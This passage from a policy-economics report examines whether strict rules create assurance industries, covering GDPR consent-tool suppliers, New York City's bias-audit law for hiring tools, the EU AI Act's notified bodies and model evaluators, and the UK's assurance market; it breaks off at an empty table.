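Consent tools provide better evidence about location, because a web page loads the consent banner from the supplier's server, so researchers can identify the supplier. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (Jha, Trevisan and colleagues, 2024) followed 11,819 European websites from 2015 to 2023. The share using a consent tool rose from about 5 percent when the GDPR took effect to 42 percent by late 2023. Two of the five researchers work for a supplier, illow.io, but these figures come from a public archive.

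Demand for compliance tools depended on how courts and regulators read the law. The share of German sites with a consent tool rose from about 10 percent in mid-2020 to 35 percent by the end of that year, after Germany's federal court ruled that visitors must agree explicitly.

Italy's regulator required proper cookie banners from June 2015, earlier than its neighbours did. By the end of 2017, the Italian company Iubenda had 90 percent of the Italian market and over 40 percent of the small European one. The early national rule had given Iubenda a lead of about three years, but Cookiebot of Denmark and OneTrust quickly overtook it once the GDPR had enlarged the market. Iubenda survived, and it appears in Jha and colleagues' December 2023 count of the world's million top-ranked websites.

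| Consent tool | Home country | Websites using it |
|---|---|---|
| OneTrust | United States | 46,144 |
| Google Funding Choices | United States | 26,921 |
| HubSpot | United States | 20,871 |
| Usercentrics | Germany | 16,077 |
| Iubenda | Italy | 13,378 |
| Cookiebot | Denmark | 12,415 |
| Didomi | France | 5,202 |

The three American tools were on twice as many websites as the four European ones. But Google and HubSpot offer theirs alongside the advertising and marketing software that websites already use. Without those two, the European tools together were on slightly more websites than OneTrust. European specialists could compete with an American specialist, but not with companies that already had the websites as customers.

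American suppliers also hold much of the European market. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,364 websites in 30 European countries. Among those with a consent tool in 2024, 24 percent used Cookiebot, 20 percent used OneTrust and up to 16 percent used Google's. The Google figure is a maximum because the method could not separate its consent tool from a related one for visitors who block ads. European tools have made much less progress in the United States. *One String to Rule Them All* (2026), a study of the privacy signals that websites send under American state laws, found OneTrust on 17.8 percent of 7,403 publishers' sites, Cookiebot on 1.0 percent and Didomi on 0.4 percent.

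Using a popular consent-banner tool did not guarantee compliance. Dimova and colleagues, one of whom works for the French regulator, checked whether websites' banners had a button to reject tracking. Among sites that had a banner throughout the study, the share with such a button rose from 3 percent in 2018 to 31 percent in 2024. Sites using Cookiebot or OneTrust were more likely to have one than sites that built their own banners, but about half of the sites using those two tools still did not. The researchers concluded that website owners had made most of the improvements and that the tools' suppliers had responded little to regulators.

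The suppliers' incentives help explain this. Jha and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of visitors refused tracking when they could do so with one click, while about 90 percent accepted it when refusing took longer. A supplier that insisted on a reject button would therefore cost its customers advertising income. Regulators usually fined the website, not the supplier. Carbon verifiers faced similar pressure from the developers who paid them.

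### Did investment and innovation leave Europe?

The evidence on displacement mostly concerns the companies that the GDPR regulates. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, studied venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies. They used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group under the rule:

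estimated effect = change in EU investment − change in US investment over the same period

Suppose investment fell by 10 percent in the EU and rose by 10 percent in the United States. The design would attribute a fall of 20 percentage points to the GDPR, because it assumes that European investment would otherwise have grown as fast as American investment. If some investors moved their money from Berlin to Boston, the design would count that money twice, as a loss in the EU and a gain in the United States. The method can therefore detect displacement but may exaggerate Europe's loss.

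Citing the first draft of a study, ITIF (2018), a think tank critical of the GDPR, reported that European startup deals had fallen by 18 percent and the money invested by more than half. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, also found a relative decline, especially for new companies and those that rely on data. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* put the decline at 36 percent. The effect was much smaller between the law's adoption in 2016 and its application in 2018, which suggests that investors reacted once fines became possible.

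Both versions cover a short period. The published data end almost a year after the GDPR took effect, according to INFORMS, the journal's publisher, which is too soon to tell a pause from a lasting loss. A follow-up paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), used data from 2014 to 2019 and found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU, and that those who stayed relied more on European partners to lead deals. This supports the claim that some foreign money left, but these data also end before the pandemic.

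*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear from Google's Play Store and halved the number of new ones in the following quarters. The study covers 4.1 million apps between 2016 and 2019. Its model of supply and demand implies that, in the long run, total app use and consumer surplus (the value people get beyond what they pay) are about a third lower than they would be without the law.

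Most of the apps that vanished had few users, so consumers lost little when they disappeared. In the model, the larger loss comes from apps that developers never launched, because they cannot tell in advance which will become popular. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022), by researchers at Oxford, disputes the starting figures. It points out that Google was removing apps from the store at the time and that the study had no control group, and argues that the study probably overestimated the exits. This criticism weakens the claim about exits more than the claim about launches, although changes in Google's policies could also have discouraged new apps. Neither figure measures movement abroad, since an app that disappears from a worldwide store has not relocated.

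*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined the advertising, analytics and other outside services used by more than 27,000 top websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of these services for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding the results. Four equal suppliers score 2,500 (4 × 25²), and if one leaves and the others split its customers equally, the score rises to about 3,333.

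Google and Facebook gained share, so a European law briefly strengthened two American companies. Most of the overall change had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising services, which regulators were watching most closely. This is the most convincing of the three studies because little else could have changed websites' choices within a week. It also shows that a law's first effects can be a poor guide to its long-term ones.

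None of these estimates puts a value on privacy. The systematic review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) found that researchers had mainly measured economic and competitive effects rather than progress towards the law's stated aims. The size of the privacy benefit is also uncertain. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the app study, says that European apps became less intrusive, but *Before and after GDPR* (2021), which compared nearly two million apps from the British app store, found little change in tracking by outside companies. The LSE study found that European security patents kept growing, which counts against a general collapse in innovation.

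### Why the law's home region did not win the software market

The GDPR put up no barrier to foreign suppliers. A company in Atlanta needed no European licence to sell record-keeping software in Lyon, and it could deliver the software over the internet. American software firms also had more venture capital and a larger home market, and many already served the multinationals with the most data to map. By regulating early, Europe gave local suppliers customers but little protection from these rivals.

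When other places passed privacy laws, suppliers could add support for each one to their existing products. California's law took effect in January 2020 and Brazil's that September. The supplier illow.io shows the same banner to visitors from the EU, Brazil and Canada. Jha and colleagues list illow.io as American, yet only 10 percent of the roughly 25 million choices its banners recorded in 2022 and 2023 came from North America. South America accounted for 48 percent and countries under the GDPR for 38 percent. These figures measure clicks, not revenue, but they show how a foreign supplier can serve markets under both the GDPR and the laws that imitate it.

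The laws that followed the GDPR therefore enlarged a market that any capable supplier could enter. European firms won part of it, and Usercentrics and Iubenda are used worldwide. Requiring audits by bodies established in the EU would probably have kept more of the work in Europe, but it would not have guaranteed exports to Brazil or California, because regulators there would have had to accept the European auditors' reports.

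## New York City's audits of automated hiring tools

Unlike the GDPR, which rarely forces a company to hire an auditor, New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The city council passed the law in late 2021, making New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). After two delays, the city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Sixteen months later, researchers who had searched for every published audit report had found only 44.

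### What the employer must do and the auditor must calculate

The law applies to software that scores, ranks or recommends candidates for a job or a promotion, for example by reading their CVs. Most employers rent this software, but they must commission the audit themselves because the city has power over employers within its borders and little over software companies elsewhere. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its careers page and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates can ask for a human assessment instead, but the employer may refuse unless another law, such as disability law, requires one.

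New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". At a minimum the auditor must test for disparate impact, meaning that a tool favours some groups over others, whether or not anyone intended it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, wrote the detailed method. If the tool decides who goes forward, the auditor calculates:

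selection rate = candidates in a group who go forward ÷ all candidates in that group

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply, and the tool passes 120 men and 81 women. The selection rates are 30 percent and 27 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.27 ÷ 0.30 = 0.9. The auditor repeats the calculation for each racial and ethnic group and for combinations such as Black women. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

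Many tools give scores and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued that this measure cannot reliably detect bias. Two groups might have equal shares above the median while one gets nearly all the top scores, so an employer that interviews only the top tenth would see few people from the other. All four researchers worked for Holistic AI, a London company that sells these audits.

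Auditors may also pool data from several employers and kinds of job, which can hide bias completely. For example, 100 men and 100 women might apply for each of two jobs. If the tool passes 50 men and 30 women for the first job, and 30 men and 50 women for the second, each job has an impact ratio of 0.6 but the pooled ratio is 1. A Stanford study reported in Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026) found that hiring tools can pass audits and still discriminate by race and role.

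The results also depend heavily on missing data. If another 100 applicants in the first example had not stated their sex, and all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the women's ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.68. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) found that 83 percent of published audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the worst case, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers thought the worst case unlikely, and the figure fell to 28 percent when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others. Some audits had more basic faults, and at least one auditor tested a tool on randomly generated scores, which cannot show how the tool treats real applicants.

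### The search for published audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, spending up to 30 minutes on each as a determined job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results reflect professional jobs more than shop and warehouse jobs.

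These figures do not show that 95 percent of employers broke the law. An employer might not use automated tools, might have decided its tools fall outside the definition, or might have posted its report where people were unlikely to find it. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, because an outsider cannot tell a violation from an exemption. They also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

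That reply is a small case of displacement, and auditors lost a possible customer. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported employers pulling back from such tools, but nobody has measured how many did.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 separate audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. About 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published a report. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor from 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year. Some of the missing reports may have appeared after the search ended.

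Employers with good results may have been more likely to publish them. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In the larger collection, 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, but the two figures differ less than they seem to because each audit contains many ratios.

### Complaints and penalties

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find violations. Applicants can report an employer for skipping the audit, the summary or the notice, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, reports only two complaints in two years. In June 2025 the department's commissioner told the city council that it had not received many complaints, had no expertise in AI or discrimination,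 and had received no new resources for the job (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described its policy as "an education-first approach".

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the department's enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the Comptroller's staff rang the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

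Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that those 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the review could find poor audits but not employers without one. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to look for violations beyond complaints, a change that would probably have brought auditors the most new customers. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, a leading supplier of these audits, and so would gain from stricter enforcement.

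Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, and no fine appears to have become public since. In early 2026, however, the department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine wants to regulate AI by enforcing existing laws, which include Local Law 144. The audit requirement seems not to have changed. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) only orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

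### Why so few employers bought an audit

The definition of a covered tool largely left employers to decide whether they needed an audit. Under the department's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. If two companies rent the same software, one that gives slightly more weight to a recruiter's opinion than to the software's output needs no audit, and it does not have to justify that choice to anyone in advance. Few vendors, if any, sell software that completely replaces human judgement, so most employers can plausibly claim to be exempt.

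The penalties are smaller in practice than on paper. They start at $500 and rise to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a full year at the top rate. But an employer that thinks it has a one in a hundred chance of being caught would expect to lose about $5,500, probably less than an audit costs. Publishing an audit is also risky, because a low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency sue for discrimination. Such cases can cost far more than the city's fines, and the law does not protect employers that publish honestly.

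Complaints could not make up for this. Rejected applicants cannot know how much weight a score carried, so they cannot tell whether the law required the employer to have an audit. Applicants cannot sue under the law either. Wright and colleagues thought that the department had no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and had rarely used it.

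New York is therefore a weak test of the idea that strict rules create exporters, because its rule was new but not strict. The rule created too little demand for audits at home for the auditors' skills or foreign demand to matter much. Carbon verifiers had plenty of work because a project could not earn credits without their signature, but a New York employer could keep hiring without an audit, and usually nobody noticed.

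### The size of the trade and the firms that won it

The 44 published reports amount to about 33 a year. There is no reliable average price, but at $50,000 each, a generous guess for such a simple calculation, they would bring in about $1.7 million a year. Auditors also did work that employers never published or that researchers missed, but even if the true number were five times as high, revenue would be only about $8 million a year, shared among the eleven auditors that Gerchick and colleagues identified and any they missed.

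Some of the reports may have required little new work. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the same vendor, HireVue, and many of the results were identical, probably because the reports drew on the same analyses. If one audit of a popular tool can serve many employers, even full compliance would create less work for auditors than if each employer needed its own audit.

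Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20 percent of the reports, and BABL AI produced 16 percent. Holistic AI is British, DCI is based in Washington, and BABL AI is based in Iowa, so none of the three largest suppliers came from New York City. Holistic AI's share was a British export created by the city's rule. Auditors need the tool's results and the applicants' race and sex, which an employer can send as a file, so there was little reason for the work to stay local.

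Some auditors tried to sell more than the legal minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which sets out BABL AI's approach, adds checks on how a company governs the tool and assesses its risks. In places with different laws, an audit with these checks would be easier to sell than a table of results by American racial categories.

The best-documented foreign work is by Eticas, an auditing firm founded in Barcelona. Its software for checking compliance with Local Law 144 adapted a broader method it already used, according to *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025). In 2020 and 2021, before New York City passed the law, Eticas audited a Latin American government's system for matching job seekers to vacancies, which was quite similar to a New York audit. It also audited hospital software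 in Brazil for the Inter-American Development Bank. The New York law thus gave an experienced firm another product, and there is little sign that firms learned auditing in New York and then sold it abroad.

Demand was also low elsewhere. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) count fewer than twenty audits and assessments published in a decade on AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They attribute this to a lack of funding and argue that auditing capacity will grow once someone pays for it. Both work with Eticas, which would benefit from such spending, but the New York figures are consistent with their argument.

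Other American governments have so far regulated AI in employment without requiring audits as Local Law 144 does. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes two examples. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned discriminatory use of AI in employment and required employers to tell employees when they use it, though the state has postponed the detailed rules. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires written notices instead of audits. Connecticut courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to buy audits that the law doesn't require.

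## The EU AI Act and its testing bodies

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, should be a better test of whether strict rules create an assurance industry than New York's law, which covers one use of AI in one city. The Act covers most uses of AI in 27 countries and provides for independent testing organisations, called notified bodies. But it lets most companies assess their own systems, and in July 2026 EU lawmakers postponed its main duties, days before they were due to apply.

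### Which systems need an outside assessor

The Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues at Germany's national accreditation body describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. The first is through the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes biometrics, education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The second is through products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. AI in this group is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the product law requires a third-party assessment.

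A company can decide that a system on the list is not high-risk because it has little influence on decisions, for example if it only tidies up files for a human reviewer. New York employers could exempt themselves in a similar way, but the EU's exemption is easier to check because the company has to write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, where regulators can see who has claimed it. The European Commission wanted to drop the registration duty, according to the European Parliament briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), but lawmakers kept it in a simpler form.

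| System | Who assesses it | Start of duties |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and other listed uses except biometrics | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards fully applied | The maker or a notified body, as the maker prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, without such standards | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in toys, lifts, medical devices and similar products | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
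| AI in machinery, cars and aircraft | Whoever the sector's own rules require | Set by the sector's rules |

A company that sells hiring software in the EU can do all the checks itself and sign its own declaration. Hiring a consultant is optional. New York requires an independent audit for the same kind of software.

A company may assess its own biometric system if it fully applies harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Until those standards exist, it must hire a notified body. Some product laws have similar rules. Notified bodies may therefore get most of their biometric work in the first years and lose some of it once the standards appear.

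Even without standards, the market for certifying biometric systems is small. The Act's biometric category covers identifying people at a distance, sorting them by physical traits and recognising their emotions. It excludes checks that only confirm a person's identity, such as unlocking a phone with a face. The Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, so those banned uses won't need certificates. When a biometric system is meant for police or immigration authorities, a public authority does the notified body's job.

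The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the market further. It moved AI in machinery out of the Act's assessment system and into the machinery law. It also specified that AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Manufacturers that could already assess their own products under a product law keep that option if they also apply standards covering all the AI requirements.

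One change brings the Act a little closer to the payment system that worked in Gujarat. A company must apply to the Commission when its high-risk system needs an outside assessment and either is built on the company's own general-purpose model or belongs to a very large online platform. The Commission delegates the work to a notified body and can withdraw the delegation if the body does it badly. The developer still pays the assessor directly but has less chance to shop around for a lenient one. This arrangement mostly excludes AI built into regulated products, so it will probably apply to very few systems.

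It is unclear how many systems will need an outside assessor. *Politics is local but AI is everywhere*, published by the FII Institute, a foundation based in Riyadh, reports that the Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to be high-risk. Of these, only systems in biometrics or regulated products could need a notified body. The paper also cites research in which nearly a third of European AI start-ups thought they were in the high-risk group and 40 percent did not know.

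Jacobs and colleagues criticise the Act for relying on other product laws. Legislators wrote those laws for hazards such as fire or mechanical failure, so whether a product's AI gets an independent check can depend on risks unrelated to AI. This reliance also favours companies that already inspect toys or medical devices, since they have the customers and much of the necessary approval.

### Assessors waiting for approval

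Only notified bodies may carry out third-party assessments under the Act, according to *Notification* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network agency. Accreditation alone does not make an assessor a notified body. A national authority must also examine it, designate it and notify the Commission and the other member states.

DEKRA (2026), a German group best known for inspecting cars, announced in March 2026 that it was the first company accredited to assess biometric systems under the Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for all three types of these systems. DEKRA urged manufacturers to get certified before the August 2026 deadline, which lawmakers then moved. Its announcement does not mention notification, and accreditation alone does not allow it to issue the certificates the Act requires.

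By mid-2026, probably no bodies, or almost none, had been notified. The best evidence is that Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected the designation procedures to begin only after the EU and national governments had adopted further rules, perhaps in early 2027. EU countries had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would run those procedures. By June 2026, only nine had named both required authorities, twelve had made partial progress and six had named none, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.

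Medical devices could be the largest source of work, since a lot of medical software already needs a notified body. Team-NB warned that the new timetable leaves less than two years to designate assessors and assess the devices, and predicted bottlenecks and a shortage of capacity. Its members would benefit from easier approval, but the warning is plausible. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines in its medical-device law, partly because there were too few notified bodies to certify everything in time.

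The 2026 regulation allows bodies already notified under a product law to assess the AI in products covered by that law for 18 months if they meet certain conditions. They must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. A body that applies just before the deadline could still be waiting when its customers need certificates.

In September 2026, TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a separate reform of the medical-device laws could take medical devices out of the AI Act. When the European Parliament's health committee voted on that reform on 3 December, the association complained that it would reduce independent testing and create exemptions from the Act. TÜV-Verband represents German inspection companies, which stand to lose business. The committee's vote is only one stage, but if the exemptions become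 law, assessors will lose what may be their biggest group of customers under the Act.

### What the postponement does to early investors

The EU published the 2026 regulation on 24 July, and it took effect three days later, less than a week before the main high-risk duties were due to apply. It delayed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

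In the regulation's recitals, the European Parliament and Council explain that they delayed the duties mainly because standards, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment were not ready in time. They concluded that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs without good reason. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that standards and other help were available. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which at least helps assessors plan.

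Some demand for assessments will come even later than the new dates. A company that has sold at least one unit of a system before the duties begin can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years under the old rules, while an identical tool launched in January 2028 would have to comply from the start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. AI companies update their products often, so many will lose the exemption fairly soon, but some may delay improvements to keep it.

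The delay is expensive for an assessor that hired early. One with four specialists in biometric systems, each paid €90,000 a year, would spend €480,000 on wages over the sixteen extra months without customers. A competitor that waited until 2027 to hire would save that money. A large group like DEKRA can give the specialists other work in the meantime, but a start-up that sells only AI assessments may have to lay them off or close. Carbon verifiers faced a similar problem when projects became scarce and they still had to keep qualified experts, although AI assessors know when their customers are supposed to arrive.

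The total loss to assessors is probably modest. Niestadt reports that the Commission expected the new timetable to save businesses between €68 million and €204 million in administrative costs, but much of that money would have gone to the companies' own staff rather than to assessors. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment of the proposal because it considered the changes technical, a view that some stakeholders rejected.

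The damage to credibility could last longer. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), a paper from a Spanish think tank, argues that announcing a far-reaching law and then delaying it weakens the EU's influence on global rules. If investors in assurance think the new deadlines might slip too, they will wait for the law to apply before paying for laboratories and staff, and the EU will lose part of the head start that early regulation was meant to provide.

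Even so, postponement was probably the least harmful option left by the summer of 2026. Without harmonised standards, a biometric company needed a notified body, and in August 2026 there was probably none to hire. Enforcing the original date might have kept biometric products off the market without creating any work for assessors. The mistake was to set a deadline before the standards and assessors were ready. Denmark's turbine scheme avoided this problem because its test station existed before the subsidy that depended on it.

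### External evaluators for general-purpose models

The postponement did not affect the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and it requires the developers of such models to test them and reduce the risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

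The safety chapter contains the EU's nearest equivalent to an audit requirement for the most capable models. Developers must test the model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it for systemic risks. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. They can also skip them if they look for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and find none, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

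After release, the developer must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, any written reasoning it produces, and a version with the fewest safeguards. This access is valuable for research, and a non-profit or a university can work on those terms, but a commercial firm would need another source of income.

When assessors are scarce, the second exception leaves evaluators with less bargaining power than notified bodies have. A company that needs a certificate cannot legally sell its product if no notified body is available, but a model's developer can go ahead without an evaluator if none is available. The code also does not require evaluators to be based in Europe. Two of the best-known specialists, METR in California and Apollo Research, which started in London, come from outside the EU, so the code could easily create work abroad,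 as New York's law did for Holistic AI.

Following the code is voluntary, and such codes have limited legal effect according to the 2026 regulation's recitals, but the duties behind it are enforceable. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, so the unit may buy in some of its expertise. These contracts could give European evaluators a steady income, though EU taxpayers would fund them.

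Early enforcement has consisted mostly of questioning developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, while civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement. Developers are more likely to pay for good external tests if they believe the Commission will look at the results.

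### Have AI companies avoided Europe?

Developers cannot escape the Act by moving their headquarters, so displacement would mainly take the form of products that they delay, simplify or withhold. Meta and Apple held back AI products from the EU in 2024, but neither case is strong evidence about the Act's high-risk rules, which did not yet apply. Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms, and Meta's dispute was mainly about using personal data to train AI. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, but Meta's 2025 licence for the Llama 4 models withheld the multimodal rights from people and companies based in the EU.

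The FII Institute cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology companies in which nearly 60 percent of developers in the EU and the UK reported delayed launches, a third had removed features to comply, and 60 percent reported getting the most advanced models late. The survey is decent evidence that companies find European regulation burdensome, but it doesn't establish how much of the burden comes from the AI Act or how much business has left for good. Companies often delay products for ordinary reasons, and the quoted results include no comparable rate for countries with lighter rules. They also combine the EU with the UK, which has no general AI law.

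Economists were divided before the Act took effect. In April 2024 the Kent A. Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of 49 economists whether the Act was likely to put European technology firms at a substantial disadvantage. ANSA's *Experts uncertain about impact of AI Act on EU tech firms* (2024) gives most of the results: 2 percent strongly agreed, 16 percent disagreed, 31 percent were uncertain and 35 percent did not answer. That leaves at most 16 percent who agreed less strongly, so about nine economists at most accepted the claim and about eight rejected it. On a second question, whether clear rules would help AI developers research and innovate, 24 percent agreed and 8 percent disagreed.

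The economists' comments are more useful than the totals. Olivier Blanchard thought that complex duties might lead some entrepreneurs to leave. Luis Garicano thought compliance costs would probably outweigh the benefits of greater openness. Jan Pieter Krahnen replied that the rules bind every developer active in Europe, wherever it is based, so European firms have no particular disadvantage. His argument is strong for sales inside the EU. It is weaker for a small European company, which usually depends on its home market, because an American rival can grow at home first and comply later. Christian Leuz added that even a real disadvantage can be worth accepting if the technology does serious harm to others.

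Like most of the GDPR studies, this evidence concerns the regulated companies, not their assessors, and it predates the Act's high-risk duties. A notified body loses a possible client if a developer keeps a biometric product out of Europe, but it still gets the work if the product launches six months late. A queue for assessment may even have caused the delay.

### Will other countries copy the Act?

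*The European Union A.I. Act 2024* (2025), a paper from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, described the Act as a possible template for other states. Some have already borrowed the Act's basic idea of stricter duties for riskier uses. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, regulates "high-impact" AI, and Vietnam passed a law with risk categories in December 2025. Others have chosen a lighter approach. Japan's 2025 law contains no fines for companies, and Canada's proposed AI act lapsed in January 2025.

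Countries can copy the Act's risk categories without creating any work for European assessors. Under South Korea's law, for example, companies need only try to get outside verification, so the market for assessments there may be small. European assessors would also need Korean regulators or buyers to accept their reports. The Act does little to encourage that, since it normally requires notified bodies to be established in the EU. A foreign body can qualify if its country has an agreement with the EU, and trading partners may well insist on the same terms for European assessors.

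The United States is the largest market that could follow the EU, and in 2024 Krahnen thought it might. Its federal government has since opposed international AI regulation. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, promised in autumn 2026 to keep seeking a global agreement on AI security despite this opposition. The EU has also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, with 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Such a body might spread common test methods, but it would not oblige American companies to buy European audits.

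Jan Eeckhout, another economist on the Chicago panel, thought that technology companies might well adopt the EU's rules worldwide, as they have done with California's. If so, some might buy European-style assessments for other markets too. Even if no other country copies the Act, European assessors can earn money from foreign manufacturers that need a certificate to sell in the EU. Medical-device assessors already do this, and AI in medical devices would be a natural addition to their work if it stays under the Act.

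## The United Kingdom's AI assurance sector

The United Kingdom has no general AI law, but British firms already sell assessments that other governments' rules require, as Holistic AI does in New York. In 2024 the government planned binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful systems, but it has mostly left AI to each sector's existing regulators. It hopes to build a world-leading assurance industry with research money, professional standards and guidance for buyers. Its success would suggest that a country can grow such an industry without strict rules.

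### What the 2024 market study counted

The most widely quoted figures come from an economic analysis that DSIT commissioned, summarised in Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*. The analysis estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA), which is roughly a firm's sales minus what it spends on supplies from other firms. DSIT published the results in November 2024, together with a survey of 1,347 business leaders, 30 interviews and focus groups with 35 members of the public.

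| Type of supplier | Firms | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
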